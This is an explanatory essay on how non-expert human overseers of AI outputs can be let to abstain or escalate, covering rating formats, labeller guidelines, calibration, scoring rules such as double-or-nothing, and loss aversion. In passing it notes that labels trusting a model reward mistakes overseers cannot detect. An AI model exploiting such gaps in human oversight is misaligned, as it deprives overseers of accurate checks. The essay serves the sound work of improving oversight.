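# Letting non-expert overseers of AI abstain or escalate: incentives, evidence and cost

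## What choices can an overseer be given besides "right" and "wrong"?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system writes, recommends or proposes to do. These people often know less about the matter than the system does. For example, a student might rate an answer about heart drugs, or an office manager might approve a change to a database. A *non-expert overseer* is someone who judges AI output in a field where they don't know enough to check it alone. If they can only choose "right" or "wrong", they must pick one even when they have no idea which is correct. Other designs let them *defer* by abstaining or escalating. To *abstain* is to decline to give a verdict on an item, with no one else named to decide it. To *escalate* is to pass the item to a more expert judge, who then decides it.

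Much of the checking falls to people without the relevant training, partly because experts are scarce and expensive, and partly because a single chatbot answers questions on subjects as varied as cardiology, contract law and Korean grammar, and no one checker covers all of them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that people would like AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to find, yet they need that same judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for procedures by which a weaker judge can check a stronger system. Such a judge also has to resist automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues add that even a trained judge may presume that the model is highly competent,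 since someone is paying to have it evaluated.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers as verdicts, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the main model. Evaluators also use verdicts to rank models on leaderboards. When an AI agent must ask before it deletes files or sends a payment, the overseer's verdict determines whether it can proceed. Random mistakes in training partly average out over thousands of labels, but a mistaken approval takes effect at once.

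### The response formats

In a *forced choice*, the overseer must pick a verdict on every item. A typical item shows two replies to the question "How should I treat a minor burn?", and the overseer marks the better one. The organiser gets a full set of labels at a predictable price, but can't tell from the data whether a label is a nurse's verdict or a guess from someone who has never treated a burn. Some developers replace the two options with a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". This records the size of the difference between the replies, but not how sure the overseer is. A person can be certain that one reply is slightly better, or guess that it is much better.

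A *tie* button suits pairs such as two equally good translations of a menu. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) analysed 3,000 comparisons from the site, using a language model to grade each question's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely as usual on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but not significantly more likely on hard questions. Ties therefore seem to reflect equally good answers more than visitors' ignorance, probably because most models get very easy questions right.

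Ties carry information about the models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs of models that voters rate almost equally, and the rate falls as the gap between two models widens. An analyst who discards ties will therefore overestimate how easily people can tell two models apart.

The "both are bad" button works differently, because voters have to compare the replies with their own standard, which changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Use of an "unsure" button could well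 drift in the same way, since it also depends on each person's own standard for how sure is sure enough.

Overseers can abstain by pressing "unsure" or "skip", but the two are recorded differently. If an overseer cannot follow a step of a mathematical proof and presses "unsure", the step stays in the data, marked to show the organiser that someone looked and could not decide. If they press "skip", the step returns to the queue or drops out. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built training data for reward models, discarded a pair of replies when an annotator could not tell which was preferable, even with a search engine and other language models. The remaining data are cleaner but also easier than the original pool, so a reward model trained on them learns from fewer of the cases that human judges cannot decide.

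With *stated confidence*, the overseer gives a verdict and a probability that it is right. For example, an overseer asked "Is this answer about the boiling point of ethanol correct?" might reply "yes, 65%". Recchia and colleagues collected such data from 192 online participants, who assigned probabilities to the possible answers before and after talking to a model and also rated their own confidence. This format records more information than any button does. After seeing the data, the organiser can choose a *confidence threshold*, the probability of being right below which the overseer should defer, and can change it later without asking anyone again. However, stating a probability takes extra effort on every item, and the numbers mean little unless people can judge their own knowledge and have a reason to report it honestly, which payment rules can give them.

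*Escalation* passes the item to someone with more expertise. For example, an overseer checking a model's answer to "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" can send it to a pharmacist. The organiser then gets a verdict and a record that the first person could not give one, but each verdict takes expert time. Escalation is also useful when the overseer grants permissions, because an agent waiting for approval to alter a database needs an answer. If the overseer can abstain instead, the design must specify whether the agent then proceeds or stops.

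### A hundred outputs, thirty out of reach

Suppose an overseer has 100 AI outputs to mark as right or wrong. They judge 70 correctly and have no way to judge the other 30, of which the model got 24 right and 6 wrong. The table shows what the organiser can expect from four ways of handling those 30, if the expert never errs.

| What the overseer does with the 30 | Labels received | Wrong labels | Wrong outputs approved | Right outputs rejected |
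|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 100 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Trusts the model | 100 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Abstains | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalates | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an overseer flips a coin to label the 30 outputs out of 100 that they can't judge, about 15 labels will be wrong, usually between 10 and 20. These look the same as the other 85, so the organiser would have to recheck all 100 outputs to find them. If the overseer can abstain on those 30 instead, an expert can go straight to them.

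Trusting the model produces fewer wrong labels than guessing, but all 6 wrong labels approve answers whose mistakes the overseer could not detect. Training on these labels rewards the model for mistakes that non-experts miss.

Organisers often ask several people to judge each item, and disagreement exposes much of the guessing. If three overseers each flip a coin on the 30 items, they will all agree on only 7 or 8, and about half of those unanimous verdicts will be wrong. Using three overseers takes 300 judgements instead of 100. It also exposes no guessing if all three trust the model, because then they agree on everything.

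The abstaining overseer in the table is idealised and knows exactly which 30 items to leave. A more ordinary person might recognise 20 of them, guess on the other 10, and needlessly abstain on 10 items they would have judged correctly. The organiser then receives 70 labels with about 5 wrong. That is about half the error rate of 15 in 100, but the 5 errors are as hard to find as before, and the organiser loses 10 correct labels.

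### Three reasons for leaving an item blank

An overseer may decline to answer because they lack the knowledge, as with a question about heart drugs. The item may also have no single right answer, such as whether a joke about a politician is offensive. Or the effort may not be worth it, as when they could check a forty-page contract in two hours but are paid for only five minutes. These cases need different remedies. An expert can settle the question about heart drugs but has no special authority over the joke, and the contract calls for more time or more money.

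A single "unsure" option often covers several kinds of doubt. In the reviewing instructions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very hard questions for AI models, "Unsure" covers doubt about whether a question fits the guidelines or whether its answer is right. Reviewers should also choose it when the person who submitted the question seems suspicious. An organiser who sees many "Unsure" marks therefore cannot tell whether to hire a subject expert or rewrite the guidelines. These reviewers judge questions written by people, with an estimated three to five minutes for each, but the same problem would arise with AI output.

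When an item has several defensible answers, raters can be asked to mark every answer they find reasonable. The answers a rater marks are called a *response set*. Suppose two groups of 100 people judge whether a chatbot's reply is rude. In the first group, 60 accept only "yes" and 40 accept only "no". In the second, 20 accept only "yes" and 80 accept either answer. If those 80 split evenly when they have to choose one answer, both groups produce the same result, 60 to 40. Their response sets differ, because everyone in the second group accepts "yes" and 80% also accept "no". No statistical correction can recover this difference from the forced choices alone, so the organiser needs to offer options that cover every combination, for example a third button for "either is reasonable".

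Forced choice can lead developers to pick a worse "AI judge", a language model that stands in for human raters. Developers usually pick the candidate that agrees best with people's forced choices. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges picked this way performed as much as 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. In simulations, one rating per item on a task with a full set of options did as well as three ratings per item on a task without one. Forced choice sometimes did more damage to judge selection than random rater error did, even at an error rate of 30%.

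These results concern raters who can see that several answers are defensible. With the cardiology question, however, there may be one right answer that the overseer cannot identify. If told to mark every answer that seems reasonable, they might well tick both boxes, and the organiser would mistake their ignorance for ambiguity in the question. A response set therefore needs a separate "I cannot judge this" option.

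### What labellers' instructions allow

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions given to labellers for 40,476 comparisons that the chip company Nvidia released for training reward models. Labellers choose among six grades of preference, ranging from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", or mark that neither response is valid. They have no option for a tie or "cannot judge", and if they consider two responses tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. They also have little room to express doubt in their written justification, which must open with a fixed formula stating which response is better and should avoid phrases such as "I think that".

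The instructions include a long list of reasons to skip a task. Nearly all concern the type of task, such as requests for medical, legal or financial advice, private data, or events after July 2024. A few serve as proxies for competence. General labellers must skip anything that needs non-trivial code, and labellers must skip tasks that need fluency in a language outside their assignment. Wang and colleagues otherwise screen for competence beforehand, requiring a relevant degree for science tasks and work experience for programming tasks. A chemist who is given a geology question has passed this screening but has no way to report that the question is outside their expertise. Three to five people rate each comparison, and the team drops those where even the three closest ratings are far apart, which removes some guesses.

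According to Android Authority, Google's old guidelines told contract raters for its Gemini models to "please skip this task" if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or maths. In December 2024 the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic passed on a new rule that raters should "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and should rate the parts they understand. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could previously have skipped a niche cardiology question. These two reports and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* all rely on internal guidance seen by the news site TechCrunch, so they count as one piece of evidence. Under the new rule, a rater who cannot follow the pharmacology in an answer can still rate its prose, and may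 rate a wrong answer highly because it is fluent.

### Calibration, discrimination and gold questions

An option to defer helps only if overseers use it on the items they are likely to get wrong, which depends on the calibration and discrimination of their confidence. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Someone who says "80%" on 50 items and gets 40 right is well calibrated at that level; if they get only 30 right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Discrimination* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

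A person can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 outputs and get 70 right. Ana says she is 70% confident every time. Her calibration is perfect, but she has no discrimination because she is as confident in her 30 errors as in her correct verdicts. Ben says "95%" on the 70 he gets right and "85%" on the 30 he gets wrong. His discrimination is perfect, but he is badly overconfident, averaging 92% confidence when only 70% of his verdicts are right. One common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ben scores 100% and Ana scores 50%, the same as chance.

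If the confidence threshold is set at 80%, Ana defers on everything and Ben on nothing, so the threshold is no use for either of them. An organiser who has studied Ben's record can catch all his errors by raising his threshold to 90%, but no threshold will separate Ana's errors from her correct answers.

To study an overseer's record, the organiser needs *gold questions*, which are items with known answers mixed in unmarked among the rest. They are expensive in the fields where oversight is hard, because an expert has to settle each one beforehand. Small numbers of them give only a rough estimate of accuracy. For example, 14 right out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Some gold questions also have to be too hard for the overseer, or the organiser will never see whether they abstain when they should. If a gold question has one settled answer, an abstention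 on it cannot mean that the item was ambiguous, but the overseer may have lacked the knowledge or not tried. An organiser who pays a flat fee for abstentions pays the same in both cases.

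## Which payment rules make honest deferral the best choice?

If overseers are paid too little for abstaining, they will guess, and if they are paid too much, they will abstain on questions they could have answered. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 unit of pay, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns an amount T between 0 and 1. An overseer who thinks their verdict has a probability p of being right expects to earn p by answering and T by abstaining. They maximise their expected pay by answering when p is above T and abstaining when it is below. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore the fee for abstaining divided by the fee for a correct verdict.

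For example, if a correct verdict pays 10 cents and an abstention pays 7.5 cents, the threshold is 75%. An overseer who is 80% sure of their verdict expects 8 cents from giving it. One who is 70% sure expects only 7 cents, so they earn more by abstaining. Overseers also have a reason to pick the verdict they think is more likely, since that raises p. When there are only two verdicts, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so an overseer should never expect to earn more by abstaining if T is below 50%.

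The incentive to defer is weak near the 75% threshold. An overseer who is 70% sure and answers anyway loses half a cent on average, while one who flips a coin loses 2.5 cents. Even people who understand the rule may be inconsistent when their confidence is close to the threshold.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose this rule for testing language models, because a test that counts only correct answers never punishes a guess. An organiser can produce the same incentives with other numbers. These three versions all have a threshold of 75%:

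| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Pay minus the abstention fee | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Subtracting 0.75 from every score in the first row gives the third row, and dividing the third row by 0.25 gives the second. Neither step changes which choice has the highest expected score. Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the penalty version. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the scores in the third row, where answering has an expected score of p − T.

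Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject an item instead of labelling it. According to *Answer or Abstain* (2026), if an error counts as a loss of 1, a threshold of T corresponds to a loss of 1 − T for rejecting an item. A threshold of 75% therefore suits an organiser who considers a blank a quarter as bad as an error.

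### Where the threshold should be

If no expert is available, an abstention leaves the item blank. Suppose a right label is worth a to the organiser, a wrong label does harm b, and a blank is worth nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, the organiser gains from it on average when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, or when p is above b/(a + b). The confidence threshold T should therefore be 3/4 if one wrong label does as much harm as three right labels do good.

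If an expert is available, the threshold depends on how good and how expensive they are. Let V be the value of a correct decision compared with a wrong one, q the probability that the expert decides correctly, and c the cost of escalating. The organiser expects p × V if the overseer decides and q × V − c if the expert does. The overseer should therefore escalate when

p < q − c/V.

Suppose a right answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin is worth $50, and a pharmacist charges $10 and is right 95% of the time. Then c/V is 0.20, and the confidence threshold for deciding alone is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If the overseer is 70% sure, the expected value is $35 for deciding alone and $37.50 for escalating, so they should escalate. If they are 80% sure, deciding alone is worth $40, so they should keep the case.

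The threshold would rise to 90% at a charge of $2.50 and fall to 45% at $25, where even an overseer with a 50% chance of being right should answer rather than escalate. The value of q should be the expert's accuracy on the cases that overseers escalate, which are probably harder than average. If the pharmacist gets only 80% of those right, the threshold at $10 falls to 60%.

A single confidence threshold is enough only when both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose an overseer must approve or reject an AI agent's command to a database. Approving a harmful command costs $100, rejecting a harmless one costs $20, and escalating to an expert who never errs costs $5. If the probability that the command is harmful is h, the expected cost is $100 × h for approving it and $20 × (1 − h) for rejecting it. The overseer should approve only when h is below 5%, reject only when h is above 75%, and escalate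 in between. An overseer who is 90% sure that the command is harmless should therefore escalate, while one who is 80% sure that it is harmful should reject it.

To reward this behaviour, the organiser could pay 7.5 cents for escalating, 10 cents for a correct rejection and 7.9 cents for a correct approval. Approving then pays more on average than escalating only when the overseer is more than 95% confident that approving is correct.

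### Paying for a stated probability

An organiser who does not yet know q or c can ask for a probability and choose the threshold later. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, a payment rule under which people maximise their expected pay by reporting their true belief.

One such payment rule follows directly from the abstention rule. The overseer gives a verdict and reports a probability r that it is right. The organiser then draws a number T at random between 0 and 1. If r is above T, the verdict counts, and the overseer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If r is below T, the overseer receives T instead. An overseer who believes the verdict has probability p of being right expects to earn p if it counts. They therefore want it to count exactly when T is below p, so they should report r = p.

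For example, an overseer who is 65% sure of their verdict on the boiling point of ethanol expects to earn 0.711 by reporting 65%, 0.680 by exaggerating to 90%, and 0.700 by reporting 50%.

The organiser can skip the random draw and pay the average payout, which is 1 − (1 − r)²/2 for a right verdict and (1 − r²)/2 for a wrong one. This is the quadratic rule Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, apart from its scale and a bonus for being right. As Moon points out, Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of threshold scores like these. The logarithmic rule, which some experimenters use to pay the judges of AI debates, is another such mixture.

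The choice of mixture determines where the overseer has the strongest financial incentive to report honestly. If the organiser draws T only from between 70% and 90%, inaccurate reports in that range cost the overseer more, but the overseer has no reason to distinguish 91% from 99%.

### The double-or-nothing rule

The organiser can apply any of these rules only where they know the right answer, which is usually only on gold questions. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a rule that pays online workers based only on their responses to gold questions. The worker can answer or skip each question. On each gold question, a correct answer scores 1/T, a skip scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The worker's bonus is a starting amount multiplied by all these scores.

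In their example, T is 1/2, there are three gold questions and the largest possible bonus is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 80 × (1/2)³ = 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer and drops to zero if any answer is wrong.

| Result on the three gold questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 3 correct | 80 cents |
| 2 correct, 1 skipped | 40 cents |
| 1 correct, 2 skipped | 20 cents |
| 3 skipped | 10 cents |
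| Any wrong | 0 |

A threshold of 1/2 makes sense for a question with four options, where a worker may be only 30% sure of the best one. The threshold has to be higher for right-or-wrong verdicts. If the threshold T were 75% and the maximum stayed the same, the bonus would start at about 34 cents and grow by a third with each correct answer.

Honest skipping pays the worker best. To prove this, suppose first that every question is gold and that the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent. Answering a question with confidence p multiplies the expected bonus by p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T, and skipping multiplies it by 1. Since p/T is greater than 1 exactly when p is above T, workers do best by answering the questions where their confidence is above T and skipping the others.

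For example, a worker might be 90%, 60% and 30% sure of three answers. Under the 10-cent rule, they can expect 10 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 21.6 cents if they answer only the first two, 18 cents if they answer only the first, and 13 cents if they answer all three.

If only some questions are gold, the worker doesn't know which, but the same choices are best for every possible set of gold questions, so they are also best on average. Because p/T grows with p, the worker should also choose the answer they think most likely.

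### Why no other rule will do

Many payment rules reward honest skipping. Shah and Zhou narrow the choice with a condition called *no-free-lunch*, under which a worker who answers at least one gold question and gets none right receives the minimum payment. The condition is mild, since it still allows a bonus for a worker with one right answer and nine wrong ones. Yet the only rule that both meets it and rewards honest skipping is the double-or-nothing rule, which pays no bonus after a single error.

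The reason is that a worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping. Otherwise they would make the wrong choice at some confidence just above or just below T. Shah and Zhou prove that this has to hold for each gold question separately, whatever the results on the others:

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

Suppose there are two gold questions and the worker gets the first one wrong. If they skip the second or get it wrong too, no-free-lunch sets their bonus at zero. "Pay if wrong" and "pay if skipped" are then both zero in the equation for the second question, so "pay if right" must also be zero, and the worker gets no bonus even if they answer the second question correctly.

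Suppose the worker makes no errors. Since "pay if wrong" is always zero, the equation becomes pay if right = (pay if skipped)/T. Each correct answer must therefore multiply the bonus by 1/T, and the budget for a perfect record determines the starting amount. The same argument works for any number of gold questions, provided the bonus is never negative. That condition is realistic because crowdsourcing platforms let organisers pay workers but not fine them.

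### What guessers and skippers earn

The obvious alternative is an additive rule. It divides the maximum bonus equally among the gold questions and pays a full share for each correct answer, a fraction T of a share for each skip and nothing for an error. This rule also rewards honest skipping, but it pays much more to people who contribute nothing. The table gives expected bonuses in cents for questions with two options, a threshold of 75% and a maximum of 80 cents.

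| Worker | Additive rule | Double or nothing, 3 gold questions | Double or nothing, 10 gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Knows 70% of answers, skips the rest | 74 | 63 | 37 |
| Skips everything | 60 | 34 | 4.5 |
| Flips a coin on everything | 40 | 10 | 0.1 |

Under the additive rule, a worker who skips everything gets 81% of the bonus of an honest worker who knows 70% of the answers. Under double or nothing with ten gold questions, that worker gets 12%. Shah and Zhou prove that, among rules that reward honest skipping and have the same maximum payment, double or nothing pays the least to people who skip everything, guess everything, or skip some questions and guess the rest.

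The organiser can't cut the pay for a blank sheet to zero. If skipping everything earned nothing, a worker whose confidence was below the threshold on every question would do better to guess at least one, because a guess might pay. Any rule that makes honest skipping the best choice must therefore also pay people who press "skip" without reading. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, show that someone who can only guess between two options earns most by skipping everything if T is above 1/2. This keeps random answers out of the labels, but it fills the expert's queue if each skip sends the item to an expert.

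### Several levels of confidence

Shah and Zhou extend the rule to more than one level of confidence. In one of their tasks, workers judged whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, and could mark each answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or choose "I don't know". An "absolutely sure" answer to a gold question multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if right and by 0 if wrong. A "moderately sure" answer multiplied it by 1.4 if right and by 0.5 if wrong, and "I don't know" left it unchanged. The expected multipliers are:

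| Worker's confidence | "I don't know" | "Moderately sure" | "Absolutely sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 1 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

A worker maximises their expected bonus by choosing "I don't know" when they are less than about 56% confident in their answer, "moderately sure" from there to 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that. In AI oversight, the organiser could send "I don't know" items to an expert and "moderately sure" items to a second non-expert.

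To build such a rule, the organiser sets two numbers for each level. The first is the confidence above which a worker should choose it over the level below, and the second is the confidence above which a worker should choose it over skipping if there were no other levels. For "absolutely sure" these are 83% and 67%. Given these numbers, a weaker version of no-free-lunch again leaves only one possible rule. This weaker version requires the minimum payment only when the worker marked every gold question they answered at the highest level and got them all wrong. A worker who is "moderately sure" and wrong three times keeps an eighth of the starting bonus.

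More confidence levels give the organiser more information, but the differences in pay between them become small. At 90% confidence, choosing "moderately sure" instead of "absolutely sure" costs only 3% of the expected bonus. Shah and Zhou still prefer a few labelled levels to an exact probability, because psychologists have found that people judge more consistently on coarse scales.

### What the proofs assume

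The proofs assume that workers try to maximise their expected pay. Overseers may also care about looking competent, or feel that skipping lets the organiser down. A salaried office manager who approves an AI agent's requests may get no payment per verdict. The proofs also assume that a worker's confidence is fixed, although a worker could often raise it by reading more carefully. Even workers who care about the bonus have to understand how it works, and Shah and Zhou don't expect that of people who do only a few tasks under the rule for a few dollars. They therefore describe their experiments, in which error rates fell, as preliminary.

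An organiser can check whether overseers respond to the rule by giving different groups different values of T. A high abstention rate alone does not show that they do, as Moon's tests of small open language models illustrate. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. People may behave differently, but they might also click a prominent "unsure" button whatever the fee.

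A worker who maximises expected pay is also indifferent to risk, and the double-or-nothing rule is very risky. With ten gold questions, someone who answers every question with 90% accuracy has a 65% chance of losing the whole bonus. Shah and Zhou reply that each task takes minutes and pays a few tens of cents, and that workers do tens to hundreds of tasks a day, so their earnings soon approach the average. This reply is weaker for a specialist who does one long review a week for a large bonus.

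An organiser who knows how a worker values money can adjust the payment rule to match. Suppose the worker's satisfaction grows with the square root of their pay, so four times the money makes them twice as satisfied. Under the 10-cent rule, a correct answer doubles the bonus but raises satisfaction by only 41%, so the worker will skip anything below 71% confidence instead of 50%. The organiser can restore the 50% threshold by starting the bonus at 1.25 cents and quadrupling it with each correct answer. But a colleague who is indifferent to risk would then answer at any confidence above 25%, so no single rule suits both workers.

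Errors also need to be independent, which may often not be true in AI oversight. For example, a batch of AI answers might all depend on whether one drug interacts with another. Suppose the overseer is 60% sure that it does, and the threshold for answering is 75%. If they answer everything, they will get either all the gold questions right or all of them wrong. With three gold questions, being right multiplies the bonus by (4/3)³, or about 2.37, so the expected multiplier is 0.6 × 2.37 = 1.42. They will therefore answer the whole batch even though they are below the threshold on every item. The additive rule avoids this problem because each item adds to the expected bonus separately.

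The answer keys to gold questions may also contain errors. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an average error rate of 6.49% for questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, and 57% for its virology section. If the key is wrong on 5% of gold questions, an overseer who answers ten of them without a mistake still has a 40% chance of losing their bonus. If they know about the errors, they also need to be 78% sure, instead of 75%, before a right-or-wrong verdict is worth giving.

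Finally, the proofs assume that workers know their own confidence exactly. Shah and Zhou relaxed this assumption in simulations by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, to the relation between confidence and accuracy. Skipping still reduced the errors left after a majority vote. However, the noise was centred on the worker's stated confidence, so the simulated workers were about as accurate as they believed, and the simulations did not test overconfidence.

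### How loss aversion moves the threshold

Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* describes how people tend to depart from maximising expected pay. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Geng and colleagues applied the theory to the double-or-nothing rule. In their model, the worker already thinks of the current bonus, Z, as theirs. A correct answer gains them Z × (1/T − 1), a wrong one loses them Z, and a skip changes nothing.

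The model's three parameters are set to average values from earlier experiments by Tversky and others. Losses count β = 2.25 times as much as gains. The felt size of a gain or loss grows with the amount raised to the power δ = 0.88, so doubling the amount less than doubles its felt size. The parameter α = 0.69 controls how much people distort probabilities, with 1 meaning no distortion. At 0.69, people weigh a 90% chance of being right as if it were 77%, and a 10% chance of being wrong as if it were 17%.

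The worker answers when the weighted gain is larger than the weighted loss. Z cancels out, which leaves the condition

p/(1 − p) > [β × (T/(1 − T))^δ]^(1/α).

With all three numbers equal to 1, this reduces to p > T. With the average values, people should skip far more often than the organiser intends:

| Intended threshold | Confidence below which people skip |
|---|---|
| 50% | 76% |
| 60% | 84% |
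| 75% | 93% |
| 90% | 98% |

These figures follow from Geng and colleagues' expression for the worker's subjective payoff. The simplified formula in their theorem also raises β to the power δ, which would give 74% instead of 76% in the first row.

Loss aversion shifts the skipping point the most. With an intended threshold of 75%, loss aversion would raise the skipping point to 87% and distorted probabilities would raise it to 83%, each acting alone. The diminishing effect of larger amounts would lower it to 72%.

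For an organiser who set the threshold at 75% because of the pharmacist's fee, this means that overseers escalate too many cases. An overseer who is 85% sure should keep the case, but sends it on. The decision would be worth 0.85 × $50 = $42.50 if the overseer made it, and is worth $37.50 after the fee when the pharmacist makes it, so the organiser loses $5. The organiser could compensate by raising the reward for correct answers. With the average values, setting T at about 48% in the payment rule would make people skip when they are less than 75% sure. Each correct answer would then roughly double the bonus instead of raising it by a third.

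This correction depends on how people think about the bonus. If they see it as money they have yet to win, a wrong answer is a missed gain and loss aversion doesn't apply. With the same average values, people would then skip below 90% confidence when the intended threshold is 75%, and below 64% when it is 50%. They still skip too much, because skipping guarantees the current bonus and they underweight a likely gain. The wording of the instructions could therefore affect how often people defer. For example, "You start with 10 cents" encourages people to think of the money as already theirs. Geng and colleagues tested their model only in simulations, so how far real overseers would shift is unknown.

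### Honest answers from people who are wrong about themselves

Suppose an overseer judges 100 AI answers about drug interactions and is 90% sure of each verdict, but only 60 are right. The simple rule pays 10 cents for a correct verdict, nothing for a wrong one, and 7.5 cents for escalating. The overseer expects to earn 9 cents per verdict, so they give all 100. They have been honest and the rule has worked as intended, but they earn an average of 6 cents per answer when escalating would have paid 7.5.

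The organiser does badly too. If a correct decision is worth $50 and the pharmacist charges $10 per item, the overseer's 60 correct verdicts are worth $3,000. Escalating all 100 items would have produced 95 correct decisions worth $4,750, or $3,750 after the pharmacist's fees, which is $750 more. An underconfident overseer, who is 60% sure but right 90% of the time, would also lose the organiser $750 by escalating everything.

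A payment rule can only act on what people believe about their own accuracy, and the same limit applies to AI models. Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked them short factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

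Double or nothing gives overconfident people very little feedback. With three gold questions, the overseer who is 90% sure expects a 73% chance of keeping their bonus but has a 22% chance. When they lose the bonus, they learn only that at least one answer was wrong, and they might blame bad luck or a faulty answer key. An additive rule would let them work out roughly how many they had missed.

Loss aversion could by chance cancel out overconfidence. At an intended threshold of 75%, a person with the average values from prospect theory skips any case where their confidence is below 93%, so this overconfident overseer would defer after all. But a well-calibrated colleague who is equally loss-averse would escalate many cases they should have decided themselves.

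A better remedy is to set each overseer's threshold from their record on gold questions, as the organiser could with the overconfident Ben. The organiser must ask for a probability to do this, because with only an "unsure" button they cannot tell verdicts the overseer was 90% sure of from those the overseer was 99% sure of.

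## How can deferral be paid for without rewarding people for not trying?

A payment for abstaining goes to overseers who never read the answer as well as to those who try and still can't judge it. A payment high enough to stop people from guessing may also stop them from looking anything up.

Suppose an overseer earns 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining. At first glance, they are 60% sure of their verdict on an AI answer about ibuprofen. Reading the drug's leaflet would make them 90% sure. If they don't read it, they do best to abstain and collect 0.75. If they do read it, they expect to earn 0.9, minus the value of the time it takes. They will therefore read it if they value that time at 0.1, which leaves 0.8, but not if they value it at 0.2, which leaves 0.7.

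In a forced choice, the same overseer would expect only 0.6 without reading the leaflet, so reading it would be worthwhile even at a cost of 0.2. The table shows how the fee affects 100 such items if the cost of studying them is spread evenly between 0 and 0.3.

| Fee for abstaining | Highest cost at which study pays | Items studied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or less | 0.30 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 67 |
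| 0.75 | 0.15 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 33 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The organiser could lower the fee to 0.60, but then an overseer who has studied an item and is still only 65% sure will answer it, even if the organiser wants them to defer when they are less than 75% sure. The fee determines both how much overseers study and whether they then answer or defer.

The fee has the opposite effect on items that the overseer was about to answer. Suppose they start 80% sure, and a closer look is equally likely to make them certain or to reduce their confidence to 60%. If they had to answer, looking would gain them nothing, because they would give the same verdict either way. With a fee of 0.75, they can abstain if their confidence drops, so looking raises their expected pay from 0.8 to 0.875. They will therefore look if it costs them less than 0.075.

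Some organisers might prefer to remove the option to abstain. Szalay (2005) shows in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* that an employer can gain by forbidding or penalising "intermediate" actions, the ones that are best when information is poor, because the employee then has more reason to gather information. Abstaining is one such action. Suppose studying an item costs an overseer 0.2 for 50 of the items and 0.4 for the other 50. Under forced choice, overseers study the first 50 and guess the rest, which produces about 75 right labels and 25 wrong ones. With a fee of 0.75 for abstaining, they study nothing and abstain on all 100. If one wrong label does as much harm as three right labels do good, the organiser gains nothing in either case. The organiser would prefer overseers to study the first 50 and abstain on the rest, which would produce 45 right labels and 5 wrong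 ones.

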